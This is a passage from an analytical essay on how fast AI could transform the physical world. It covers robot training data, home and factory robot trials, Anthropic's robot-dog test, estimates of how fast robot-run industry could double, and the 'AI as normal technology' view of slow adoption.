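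The largest robot dataset Goldberg knew of held about one year of recordings, which companies had collected in under a year. At that rate, it would take 100,000 years for robots to have as much data as a chatbot. But the rate depends on how many machines are recording.

| Source of data | Years of data collected per year | Time to reach 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Goldberg's starting rate | 1 | 100,000 years |
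| 1,000 robots, 8 hours a day | 333 | 300 years |
| 10,000 robots, 8 hours a day | 3,333 | 30 years |
| 100,000 robots, 24 hours a day | 100,000 | 1 year |
| Figure's video of people at work | about 1,800 | 56 years |
| The same video at 100 times the rate | about 180,000 | 7 months |
| 200,000 simulated robots at normal speed | 200,000 | 6 months |

Figure pays people to film themselves doing chores and jobs. In *Introducing Index*, it reports that they upload 4.9 years of video a day and says it is on a path to a hundred times more.

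The bottom three rows of the table are too optimistic, because a year of video or simulation teaches a robot less than a year of real robot data. If a year of video taught a tenth as much, 56 years would become 560. Goldberg points out that exact finger movements are very hard to recover from a flat picture. He also says that simulation works well for walking and flying but badly for handling objects, since tiny errors in friction or shape can make a robot drop a glass of water. So simulation could close the data gap for balance within months but leave most of it open for handling objects.

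But video has turned out to be more useful than he expected. *EgoScale* (2026) reports that robots handled objects better as the amount of first-person human video in their training rose from 1,000 to 20,000 hours. Physical Intelligence, a company that develops robot models, found that its models began to learn from video of people once the models had trained on enough varied robot data. Before that, they represented human and robot movements as unrelated.

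The amount of data has also grown quickly since Goldberg wrote. Xiaomi's 100,000 hours come to about 11 years, and *RoboJEPA* (2026) mentions a model, Dyna-2, trained on more than a century of human and robot video. The century of video is a hundred times Goldberg's figure, although little of the increase is the teleoperated data he had in mind.

Goldberg proposes putting robots to work early on narrow tasks, using traditional engineering where learning isn't reliable enough, and collecting data while they work. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years from machines that sort packages. The sorting work pays for the data collection, but sorting packages teaches a robot little about other tasks, such as making beds.

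### How much more data helps

His estimate assumes that a robot needs about as much data as a chatbot. Nobody knows whether it does, but recent experiments give some idea. When Xiaomi tested its robots on four household tasks in unfamiliar places, a model with no earlier training on movement succeeded 26 per cent of the time. Training on about 2,500 hours of handheld-gripper data raised that to 53 per cent, and 20,000 hours raised it to 75 per cent, though the last doubling of the data added only six percentage points.

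*GE-Act 2.0* (2026) reports a harder test, on tasks the robots had not practised. One robot's success rate rose from 17.1 per cent with 300 hours of data to 27.3 per cent with 5,000 hours and 44.1 per cent with 30,000. That is an average gain of about 13.5 points for each tenfold increase in data. At that rate, the robot would reach 100 per cent with roughly 400 million hours, or 47,000 years, of data, which is about half of Goldberg's figure. But between 5,000 and 30,000 hours the gain was about 22 points for each tenfold increase, and at that rate the robot would need only about 1,300 years of data. Neither figure is a serious forecast, because success rates usually level off before they reach 100 per cent, and the larger models had more computing as well as more data. But the difference between them shows that today's results are compatible with very different waiting times. *Elucidating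 the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (2026) found similarly steady gains for each doubling of data, but only up to 3,000 hours.

A robot needs much less data if it only has to learn one job. Xiaomi's trained model learned four new tasks, including loading laundry and refilling a printer, from an average of less than ten hours of practice each, and then succeeded in 75 per cent of its attempts. But on RoboDojo, a set of simulated tasks that test abilities such as precision and memory, it succeeded only about 14 per cent of the time, the best result of the ten models compared.

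### Binder's argument from remote work

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that an AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot, because remote jobs include mechanical engineering and animation, which take spatial reasoning and a good sense of how objects move. He also argues that robots mainly lack a good enough mind, not good enough hardware, since they can already do skilled work when a person steers them. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and they have built structures under the sea and performed surgery through machines.

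His conclusion follows almost by definition if "every remote job" includes steering a robot. But an AI could meet common definitions of AGI without being able to do that. The LEAP survey's definition, for instance, leaves out physical tasks, so an AI that met it might still steer robots badly.

Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a laboratory for robot safety, object that acting in the world takes many separate abilities, so robotics isn't a single problem that a very clever language model will solve. Engineers still have to adapt current models to each task and each robot body. Binder could answer that an AGI would do this itself, by collecting data and training controllers as human engineers do now. That seems right, but those engineers need months of trials with real machines, and the AI would need some real trials too.

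Binder's argument from teleoperation holds up fairly well on touch. For years surgeons operated through robots that gave them almost no feeling of what the instruments were pressing on. Binder also mentions the split hook, an artificial hand with two rigid fingers and no sense of touch, which people use to farm and weld. These cases prove that a lot of skilled work is possible with poor touch, but not that all of it is, because people chose teleoperation for jobs that suited it. Binder would change some of the other jobs, for example by fixing a tool directly to the robot's arm so the robot doesn't have to grip anything.

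Reaction time looks like a bigger obstacle, since a glass that slides off a table hits the floor in about 0.4 seconds and a large AI model can take longer than that to begin its answer. Engineers get around this with two models. In Figure's *Helix*, a slow model interprets the scene and decides what to do, while a small, fast one sends the robot 200 commands a second. People take about a quarter of a second to react to what they see. A general AI in a distant data centre could therefore direct a robot well enough if a fast controller suited to that robot's body handled the detailed movements.

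Teleoperation is weakest as evidence about wear. An operator may use a manipulator for an hour with a technician nearby, whereas a robot that replaces workers has to run for years. Brooks says nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use. Figure redesigned the electronics in its robots' forearms and wrists after a trial at a BMW factory, according to Sacra's *figure ai*. That trial lasted about 1,250 working hours, equal to only 52 days of non-stop use. Binder's claim that hardware isn't the bottleneck is right for industrial arms with simple grippers, which already work for years, but it is still unproven for humanlike hands.

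### Anthropic's robot dog

Anthropic has tested how well a general-purpose model can use a robot it wasn't trained for. In the first round, described in *Project Fetch* (2025), eight Anthropic researchers with no robotics expertise tried to program robot dogs to fetch beach balls. The team with access to Claude finished its tasks in about half the time of the team without it.

In June 2026 a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, tried the programming tasks alone, except that a researcher plugged in a laptop, typed the first instruction and approved the model's commands. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports how long the model and each human team took on the four tasks that both teams had completed, such as connecting to the robot dog's camera.

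| | Time for the four tasks |
|---|---|
| People without Claude | 361 minutes |
| People with Claude (August 2025) | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | under 10 minutes |

But Claude couldn't fetch the ball. It got the dog behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but with too little control to bring it back. People steering the dog by hand could do this after some practice, by watching where the ball went and correcting each push. The human teams hadn't written a program that could do it either, though a researcher with more robotics experience later succeeded.

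This is Moravec's paradox on a small scale. Claude did the part that resembles office work nearly twenty times faster than the better team, but it was worse than an amateur with a controller at the part that resembles football. The test was also easier than it sounds, because the manufacturer's software moved the dog's legs. In Binder's favour, Anthropic hadn't tried to improve Claude at robotics, and the year before, the best Claude model had got stuck trying to connect to the dog. By December, Opus 4.7 was no longer Anthropic's best model, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had already controlled several real robots.

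### Demonstrations, trials and paid work

Figure's 56 per cent result comes from the most informative home test so far. The company rented 30 homes around San Francisco and sent in robots running its Helix 2.5 model, without collecting any data there first. The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* describes strict rules. For instance, a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys in a room, and it failed if a person had to step in for safety. Salvador's *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026) reports that a version of the model not trained on human video succeeded only 9 per cent of the time.

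So robots can learn something from video of people that carries over to new homes, which counts against Brooks's doubts about Figure's method. But the robots had practised the same three chores elsewhere, and only the homes and objects were new. Brooks had also quoted a colleague, Benjie Holson, who explained that folding towels needs little touch and no great precision. And a 56 per cent success rate is still low for a customer. If success on each chore is independent and equally likely, a robot would complete all three on only about 18 per cent of visits.

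Robots do better in factories, where the objects and surroundings hardly change. Maxam (2026) reports in *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory* that the robots sorted parts for the whole shift, and that their success rate rose from 90.2 per cent in March 2026 to 98 per cent by July. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reports a company's claim that its G2 robot did 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error. At a 98 per cent success rate, a robot working at that pace would make about 46 mistakes a shift. Even if the company's claim is right, the G2's true error rate could plausibly be as high as one in 760 tasks, or about three mistakes a shift.

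| Robot | Amount of work | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Figure's Helix 02 | A few tasks, such as opening bottles | Autonomous demonstration |
| Figure's Helix 2.5 | 420 attempts at three chores | Company test in rented homes |
| Xiaomi's humanoids | One eight-hour shift | Trial in the company's own factory |
| G2 | 2,283 tasks in eight hours | Trial in a customer's factory |
| Figure 02 at BMW | More than 90,000 parts in ten months | Pilot, with extra safety barriers |
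| 1X's NEO | Home robot on sale to early buyers | Basic autonomy, with remote human operators for harder tasks |
| Ambi's sorting machines | More than 100 million packages in four years | Lasting commercial use, with human help a few times an hour |

The only machine in this table that has clearly done lasting autonomous work is also the least humanlike. The BMW pilot comes closest among the humanoids, and Sacra reports that 40 newer Figure robots have since gone to the same factory. But the number of parts moved doesn't show how often a person had to help. NEO's owners can book a remote expert to take over unfamiliar chores, so a finished chore isn't evidence that the robot did it alone. Lou Lingtong, who runs a company that makes sewing robots, told Xinhua that humanoids can do individual steps well but cannot yet run a whole production process without people.

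Ambi's figures also show that a robot needn't be nearly perfect to be worth using. They imply about 500 packages an hour for each machine, so dropping three an hour would be a failure rate of about 0.6 per cent. That is acceptable because someone can pick up a dropped package, but a hospital could not use a robot that dropped one patient in 170.

### Self-driving cars

Driving is the best-known case of a robot skill that arrived late and then spread. In 2004 the American defence research agency DARPA held a desert race for driverless cars, and none got further than about seven miles. Google began its driverless car project in 2009, and for years executives at several companies kept promising that such cars would arrive soon. The first cars could drive well on most roads by the early 2010s, but a car that handles 99 per cent of situations can't work as a driverless taxi if the rest include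 children running into the road. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, didn't open a fully driverless service to the general public until October 2020, in Phoenix. It reported about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 250,000 a year later.

People who dismissed self-driving cars in 2018 because of broken promises were right for the next few years, but the cars did work within ten. Humanoid robots could follow the same course, with a useful product arriving a decade after an impressive demonstration. Once the product works, the company can copy its software to every new machine.

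The comparison with self-driving cars could mislead in either direction. Alt and colleagues point out that a car stays safe mainly by avoiding contact with things, while a robot that handles objects has to touch them constantly. Cars were also a mature technology before anyone automated them, whereas humanlike hands are still immature. But a factory can keep people away from a robot and tolerate many small failures, and a city can't do either with cars.

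Even successful driverless cars rely on people. Goldberg and Brooks both note that staff watch Waymo's cars remotely and guide them when something unfamiliar happens. A critic can fairly say that such cars aren't fully autonomous, but the staff give this guidance from a computer over a network, and AGI by definition could do that kind of job. If AI took it over, the remaining human work would be physical, such as cleaning, repairing and charging the cars.

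## How fast robots and factories could multiply

Even if AI learns to run robots well, the world has far too few robots to replace its workers, and a critic can reasonably expect factories to take many decades to build enough. Some researchers instead expect an industrial explosion, in which machines build more machines without human labour and output compounds. By two estimates, such an economy would double in size about every year, while the number of industrial robots now doubles every six to eight years.

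### Robots in 2026

At the end of 2025 the world's factories had 5 million industrial robots, 9 per cent more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). Most are arms that weld, lift and assemble. Factories installed more than 600,000 in 2025, so roughly 190,000 old ones must have gone out of use. The federation, a trade body, expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

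Factories could use many more robots without any new technology. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) counts 152 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees worldwide, but 1,066 in South Korea. If factories everywhere matched South Korea, the world would have about 35 million robots, which is less than three doublings of today's number.

Humanoids are a much smaller business, and estimates of its size vary. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports just over 22,000 shipped in the first half of the year. IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). The head of a Chinese industry body claimed more than 40,000 for China alone, according to 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*. The counts may differ because some include robots with two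 arms on a wheeled base. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports that Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 in the first nine months.

Few of these robots work in factories or warehouses. According to Counterpoint Research, more than 60 per cent went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data, while 13 per cent went to manufacturing and 5 per cent to warehouses. Those last two uses together accounted for about 4,000 robots in six months.

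Chan (2026), in *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year*, reports that humanoid robots cost $46,000 on average in 2025, with some Chinese models under $6,000 and one with finely controlled hands at about $99,000. The maker of the $99,000 model had built only a few hundred by June, but said it could deliver 5,000 in the year if it got the orders. China has more than 140 humanoid manufacturers, and its government has warned of a bubble. So the main limit on humanoids in 2026 is that they can't do enough useful work, and some companies could already build more than they can sell.

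IDC (2026) forecasts annual shipments of more than 510,000 humanoid robots by 2030. If the 2026 total is about 50,000, as Counterpoint expects, output would have to double every 14 months. That is close to the pace of an industrial explosion, but it is much easier for one new product because humanoid makers can buy steel, motors and electricity from an economy thousands of times their size. In an industrial explosion, the mines, power stations and machine-tool factories would all have to grow that fast too.

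### Why the doubling time matters

The federation says the stock of industrial robots more than doubled in seven years, so the latest doubling took slightly less than that. Forethought had earlier estimated a doubling time of six years. At 2025's growth rate of 9 per cent, the next doubling would take about eight years.

Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024. The table shows how long ten doublings take at different rates, and how long it would take to reach 600 million robots, an invented target that is 120 times the present stock. If one robot working around the clock replaced three people, 600 million robots would do the work of 1.8 billion people.

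| Doubling time | Time to 600 million robots | Time for a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 55 years | 80 years |
| 6 years | 41 years | 60 years |
| 2 years | 14 years | 20 years |
| 1 year | 7 years | 10 years |

Timothy Lee's view that machines will need human workers for decades is right if the stock of robots keeps growing at its present rate, but wrong if its doubling time falls to a year soon after robots become skilful enough. A ten-year delay in getting skilful robots would affect the date when machines can do without human workers less than a doubling time of six years instead of one would.

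### People directed by AI

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe three stages of an industrial explosion in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. In the first stage, an AI would direct human workers, so it would not need robots. The workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that the AI could watch and advise them as they worked. It could also use the recordings to reorganise whole factories and coordinate large projects.

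Forethought estimates that AI directing human workers could raise physical output about tenfold. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, and the best firms produce about three times as much as the average firm. Output might double again as people who lost office jobs to AI took up manual work. Multiplying 2 by 3 by 2 gives 12, which Forethought rounds to 10.

The combined gain would probably be smaller than the product of the three factors. The best firms may do well partly because they hire the best workers, so the first two factors may overlap. Those firms may also have better machines, which advice can't supply. And a factory that doubles its staff without buying more equipment will not double its output. If each of the three gains were half as large, the total would be 1.5 × 2 × 1.5, or 4.5 times. That would still be a huge change, and it wouldn't depend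 on robots becoming less clumsy. But it could happen only once, because people can work only so efficiently, and growth would compound only if factories could make more workers.

### Forethought's two routes to a year

In the second stage, robots take over all physical work, including making robots. A network of factories would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, and the network as a whole could build another like it, even though no single robot would copy itself. Forethought estimates how fast this could happen in two ways, both of which assume today's machines and plenty of cheap AI to run them.

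One way is to divide the value of US manufacturing's physical capital, such as buildings and machines, by the value that manufacturing adds in a year. The note gives these as $5.4 billion and $2.6 billion for 2022, but it must mean trillions. The Bureau of Economic Analysis put manufacturing's value added at $2.67 trillion that year, in the series republished as FRED's *Gross Domestic Product* (2026), and the Economic Report of the President's *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry* (2025) gives $2.68 trillion. The capital figure can't be in billions either, because construction alone held $458 billion of capital, according to CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*. The mistake doesn't affect the result, since both figures are too small by the same factor.

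Manufacturing takes about two years to produce as much as its own capital is worth (5.4 divided by 2.6). Forethought expects AI to make factories two to four times as productive, which would cut the doubling time to a year or less. It recognises that human labour accounts for roughly half the costs, but expects running factories day and night to make up for this.

This method is crude. Construction added $1,114 billion of value in 2022, so the same division implies that its capital could double in five months, which is implausible. Construction looks productive for its capital because people do so much of the work, and robots that replaced them would be additional capital. Manufacturing is less extreme, but almost half of its value added comes from non-durable goods such as food, paper and chemicals, and a food factory doesn't make parts or materials for another factory.

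The second method is to calculate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would earn back its price in five months.

Forethought lengthens this doubling time considerably. The price of a robot today includes only a small share of the factory's cost, because the factory will make robots for years. If the number of robots has to double every year, new factories must be built constantly, and each has only a year to repay its cost instead of perhaps ten. Building a factory in weeks would also cost far more than building one in a year or two. These problems mostly disappear at a doubling time of about two years. Forethought then halves that to about a year by assuming that half the cost of a robot is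 human mental work that AI would do almost for free.

The calculation uses today's wages, but once millions of robots were competing for manual jobs, an hour of manual work would be worth much less and each robot would take longer to pay for itself. Forethought puts less weight on this method than on the first, and its appendix ends with an estimated doubling time of "a few years, rather than months or decades". It cites solar panels, smartphones and electric cars as precedents, which each doubled about every two years at times of high demand. They show that industry can sustain such growth for a single product, with human help.

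### Whether growth would speed up

If robots also become cheaper to build, the doubling time will shrink. Forethought collected estimates of how many times production has to double before costs halve. The figure is about 3 for the whole economy, between 1 and 10 for chemicals, and only 0.2 for computer chips, which are an exception. Forethought concludes that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

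The effect builds up quickly. The table assumes the first doubling takes a year and each later one is shorter than the one before it by the same proportion.

| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Length of the tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Costs never fall | 1 year | 10 years |
| 5 | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 3 | 1.5 months | 4.4 years |
| 1 | 17 hours | 2 years |

Nobody could build a factory in 17 hours with anything like present technology, so the last row mainly shows that the rule must fail at some point. The middle rows are less implausible, but they are based on the history of other industries. Forethought found no reliable figures for robots.

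Market forecasts are much more cautious. Morgan Stanley expects the average humanoid to cost $21,000 by 2050, according to Chan, so the price would halve about once in 22 years. The research firm Omdia expects annual shipments of advanced robots to pass a million in the early 2030s, up from about 13,000 humanoids in 2025, which is more than six doublings. By Forethought's range, costs would halve at least once by then and perhaps six times. The two forecasts may be compatible if manufacturers keep adding better hands and sensors, so that buyers get a more capable robot for the same money. But Morgan Stanley clearly doesn't expect anything like an industrial explosion.

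### Binder's input-output method

Damon Binder estimates the doubling time with input-output analysis, a better method because it accounts for what each industry needs from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed it in the 1930s. It uses tables that record what industries buy from each other. For example, an aluminium smelter buys electricity, ore and machinery, and an aircraft factory buys aluminium. The US government's most recent full tables are for 2017 and cover 402 industries. Other tables record the buildings and equipment that each industry holds.

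John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy of industries that supply one another could grow if all its output went into expansion. The industries have to grow together, in proportions that give each just enough of what the others make. Today's economy can't do this because new factories would have no one to staff them. Once robots can do every job, industry can produce its own workers along with everything else it needs.

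With a single industry the calculation is short. Suppose the economy makes one good, which serves as both material and machinery. Let *a* be the amount that production uses up for each unit of output, including the replacement of worn-out machines, and let *b* be the capital needed to make one unit a year. Capital of *b* then yields a surplus of 1 − *a* each year. If all of it becomes new capital, the economy grows at the rate

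$$g = \frac{1-a}{b}$$

With the invented values *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.9, *g* is 0.67 a year. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by *g*, or about 1.04 years. If each unit of output needed twice as much capital, the doubling time would be twice as long.

Binder's full calculation also gives roughly a year, and tables for other rich countries give similar results. Binder measures physical output rather than GDP because prices would change so much in an economy where machines made everything. The growth comes from copying existing machines, so it doesn't depend on any new invention. The result seems startling mainly because people now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest only replaces what has worn out.

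Such an economy would make machines, materials and energy but very little for people to consume. Binder finds that it would double every 20 months if it reinvested only half its output. He thinks most owners would reinvest more than half, because a country that started two years ahead of a rival would have four times the rival's production. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would make the doubling time closer to two years than one.

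### The cost of machine labour

The result depends little on the price of robots. Robots and their computer chips make up a small share of total output in Binder's calculation, so making them ten times as expensive would hardly change the growth rate. He expects a humanoid to cost tens of thousands of dollars if built at a carmaker's volumes, because it uses much the same kinds of parts as a car. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. At the average price for 2025, it would take about nine weeks.

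Binder also expects AI's mental work to be cheap. For jobs that AI can already do, such as transcription and routine translation, it usually costs far less than a person, and the cost of a given level of ability falls quickly each year. Even if the first AGI cost as much as the people it replaced, he thinks it would cost a fraction of that within a year. A shortage of chips could keep the price up for longer, since many firms would want the same AI at once, but firms would still have reason to use it wherever its work was worth more than it cost.

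### Starting from today's factories

The annual doubling applies to an economy already made up of the right machines. Today's economy has plenty of restaurants and clothes shops but few automated factories and few of the machine tools needed to build them. Binder therefore also modelled the transition, using a simpler table of 71 sectors and several assumptions about how much consumption people would give up now to have more later.

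Total production takes several years to double in this model. Electricity generation first doubles in about four years, then again in two. The first doubling is slow because power stations are expensive and the economy already has a lot of them. Robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years. Investors bid against everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so goods become more expensive at first, and more people may work in factories during the boom than before it.

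This slower forecast is more useful for judging the physical objection, since an industrial explosion would have to start from an economy like the present one. It is still far faster than Lee's estimate of decades, but it suggests that people would see the change clearly in electricity demand and machine tool prices for several years before machines could manage without them.

### What the estimates take for granted

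Both estimates assume that the hardest steps have already been completed. Binder assumes AGI and argues that it could run robots. Forethought assumes that AI can already control robots as well as people control their bodies. In 2026 the best home robots still failed at almost half their chores. A doubling time of one year is therefore not a forecast for 2027 or any other year, and someone who doubts that robots will ever be skilful enough has no reason to accept it. The estimates do count against the objection that, even with skilful robots, building enough of them would take a century.

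Delays are a second concern. A large chip plant takes years to build, and a mine or a power line may wait years for a permit before anyone starts digging. In the one-industry model, if new capital becomes useful only *L* years after the economy has paid for it, the growth rate satisfies

$$g\,e^{gL} = \frac{1-a}{b}$$

The same values of *a* and *b* then give these results.

| Wait for every new factory and machine | Doubling time | Thousandfold increase |
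|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 years | 10 years |
| 1 year | 1.6 years | 16 years |
| 2 years | 2.0 years | 20 years |
| 5 years | 3.1 years | 31 years |

With a one-year delay, the simple model gives roughly the same result as Binder, who finds that the economy still doubles in well under two years when he includes construction times. Even with a five-year delay for everything, growth would still be about twice as fast as the recent growth in industrial robots. So permits and building times could make growth that would take ten years take thirty, but they would have to keep getting longer to prevent it altogether.

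Rare inputs are harder to dismiss, because a shortage can limit production even when the input is a tiny part of costs. Binder points out that mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so even large increases in its cost would do little harm. In the simple model, if an input that takes 1 per cent of output becomes ten times as expensive, *a* rises from 0.40 to 0.49 and the doubling time from 1.04 to 1.22 years. This argument holds only if more money buys more of the input. A chip plant might need a very pure material from a few mines that no one can expand in time. Engineers often find substitutes, and a capable AI might find them faster, but they would still have to test and build them. Meanwhile, the scarce input would limit everything made with it.

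Input-output tables are bad at revealing this kind of bottleneck. Even with 402 industries, each row combines thousands of products, so the most advanced chips are grouped with much simpler ones. The tables are also in dollars, which makes a cheap but irreplaceable part look unimportant. Only one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips, and those machines need specialised parts from many other firms. An AI could use older chips, but it would need more of them and more electricity to do the same amount of thinking.

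The method's track record doesn't settle the matter. In 1945 Leontief used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. But that projection covered five years in an economy that stayed fairly similar, while Binder's economy changes almost all of what it makes and grows to many times its size. Nobody has run a complete supply chain, from ore to finished machine, without people. The first attempt would surely reveal jobs that no table lists because workers do them without being asked.

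Some of Binder's assumptions could make his estimate of growth too slow. The 2017 methods suited human workers on human wages, but a factory without people could run all night and would not need lighting or car parks. Forethought's podcast interview with Binder also covers why a fast-growing economy would want cheap, disposable buildings. After five years of annual doubling, a factory from the first year would provide only about 3 per cent of total capacity, so there would be little reason to build it to last fifty years. These savings might be larger or smaller than the delays, so "about a year" is best read as a rough figure for a machine economy that works, and several years is quite possible.

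### Tasks that resist automation

One objection is that robots may learn most physical jobs but never all of them. Binder replies that this would matter less than it seems, because people whose jobs were automated could do the remaining ones. If one task in 20 still needed a person, production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. Amdahl's law gives the same limit when 95 per cent of a job becomes instant. Binder thinks that by the time production has grown that much, someone will probably have worked out how to automate the rest.

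The reply assumes that people can move easily into the remaining jobs. If those jobs were repairing high-voltage equipment or aligning the optics in a chip plant, most former office workers would need years of training, and some would never be good at it. The limit also falls quickly as the share of tasks that can't be automated rises. If that share were one in five, production could grow only fivefold. Binder is confident that the last tasks will be automated, but this is a guess, since they would be last because every earlier attempt to automate them had failed.

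Even so, a limit of 20 or even 5 times today's output does little to support the claim that AI could never have large effects on the physical world. Producing five times as many vehicles, weapons and power stations as today would be a very large effect. The tasks that still need people matter more for Lee's argument that an AI would be unable to survive without them. If one task in 20 needed human hands, an economy 20 times the present size would keep all human workers busy, depend on them as completely as today's does, and be vulnerable to strikes.

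### Energy and raw materials

Growth at this pace can't continue for long. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts of power, and the sunlight reaching the Earth delivers about 10,000 times as much. If energy use doubled every year along with output, it would reach a tenth of that sunlight in ten years and exceed it in fourteen. Most of the energy would end up as heat, which would warm the climate enough to cause problems well before then, even without any carbon dioxide emissions.

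Forethought puts the limit much further away. It calculates that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching Earth could run 100 trillion humanoid robots, if each used as much power as a human body. Supplying them with solar panels that turned a fifth of the light into electricity would mean covering at least a quarter of the planet, an area equal to most of its land. The calculation leaves out the energy for the mines, smelters and factories that make the robots, and for everything the robots make. Forethought admits that it ignores other kinds of capital, and that one of these could limit the growth of the rest.

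The limits that growth would reach sooner are less severe. Binder expects oil to run short first, with the cheap reserves gone once the economy is several times larger. Coal and natural gas would last much longer, though climate damage would be a reason to stop burning them. He thinks there are enough minerals for an economy far larger than today's.

These limits would end an industrial explosion, but only after it had changed the world. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That is three to four doublings, and would use about a thousandth of the Earth's sunlight if energy use rose in proportion. The planet's limits are therefore a valid objection to the thousandfold increase and to growth beyond it, but not to the first tenfold increase.

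### Nanotechnology

The third stage in Forethought's account is by far the most speculative. Once factories can't build large machines any faster, they would start to make smaller ones, since small things are generally quicker to build. Eventually, machines on the scale of atoms would assemble almost any structure that physics allows. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, calls this atomically precise manufacturing and discusses the case for doubling times of a week.

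The argument is based on how fast living things multiply. Some bacteria double in hours, but Forethought accepts that they may be too simple to build complex machines, so it turns to animals with brains. In good conditions, a fruit fly population can double in days and a rat population in about six weeks. Forethought concludes that a doubling time of days or weeks is a reasonable limit on how fast machines could ever multiply.

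Living things show that small objects can copy themselves quickly. But rats can double their numbers in six weeks only if something else supplies their food, and plants and farmers have already done much of the chemistry. Rats also make only more rats, whereas the machines Forethought has in mind would have to build, directly or through other machines, everything in a modern economy. No animal offers a precedent for that. When Forethought extends its cost curves to the Earth's supposed limit of 100 trillion robots, the doubling time ranges from a few days to less than a second, which is too wide a range to be more than a little guide to what engineers could achieve.

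An AI that designed an atomic-scale assembler would also have to make the first one with existing laboratories and factories, and would probably fail many times before one worked. Lee's point that Szilard needed a government to build the bomb applies even more strongly here, because Szilard at least had experiments showing that uranium could split.

Such machines could speed up growth enormously if better tools eventually made them possible, but neither estimate of a one-year doubling time depends on them. Binder's estimate uses the production methods of 2017, so a critic who dismisses nanotechnology as science fiction still has to explain why ordinary factories, staffed by robots instead of people, could not build more factories.

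## How fast institutions adopt AI

Robots could staff new factories only if somebody chose to build the factories, trusted AI to run them and had permission to do so. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think such decisions will slow AI down far more than any lack of ability. *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes this case and puts the largest economic and social effects decades away. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they expect AI to change a great deal, though gradually. They also think people can stay in control.

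### Four stages

The essay divides a technology's path into invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. The examples in the table come from Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* slides for the World Bank.

| Stage | What happens | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods | Large language models | Limited computing power, and researchers who crowd around the same ideas |
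| Innovation | Companies turn the methods into products | An AI code editor | Products have to learn from real use, where mistakes are costly |
| Adoption | A person, team or firm decides to use a product | People making simple apps for themselves | Habits, and the time it takes to learn |
| Diffusion | Use spreads, and firms, customs and laws change to suit it | Extreme personalisation | Reorganisation, regulation and the need for collective decisions |

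A better model directly advances only invention, so Narayanan and Kapoor think their forecast would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. They add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about the forecast. The mathematical results of 2026 weakened several other objections but barely affected this one. To test it, we have to look at how people use AI.

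### Rules, reliability and reorganisation

Safety is one reason institutions adopt AI slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Newer methods can fail in ways that testing misses. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already found. Regulators and new laws such as the EU's AI Act require caution with products like this.

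Reliability is a problem even where no regulator is involved. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars also improved through repeated practice, but far more slowly, because each move onto busier roads had to be safe. Much of what employees know is also unwritten, so an AI may have to learn a job separately in each firm. Exam results don't reflect this difficulty. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10 per cent of candidates on the American bar exam, which tests knowledge of the law much more than the judgement a lawyer needs to prepare a case.

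The essay's main historical example is the electrification of factories. According to the economist Paul David, electric generators had almost no visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. A steam engine drove a factory's machines through a central shaft, and owners gained little by replacing the engine with an electric motor. The large gains came when they rebuilt their factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people. Each industry had to experiment to find out what worked.

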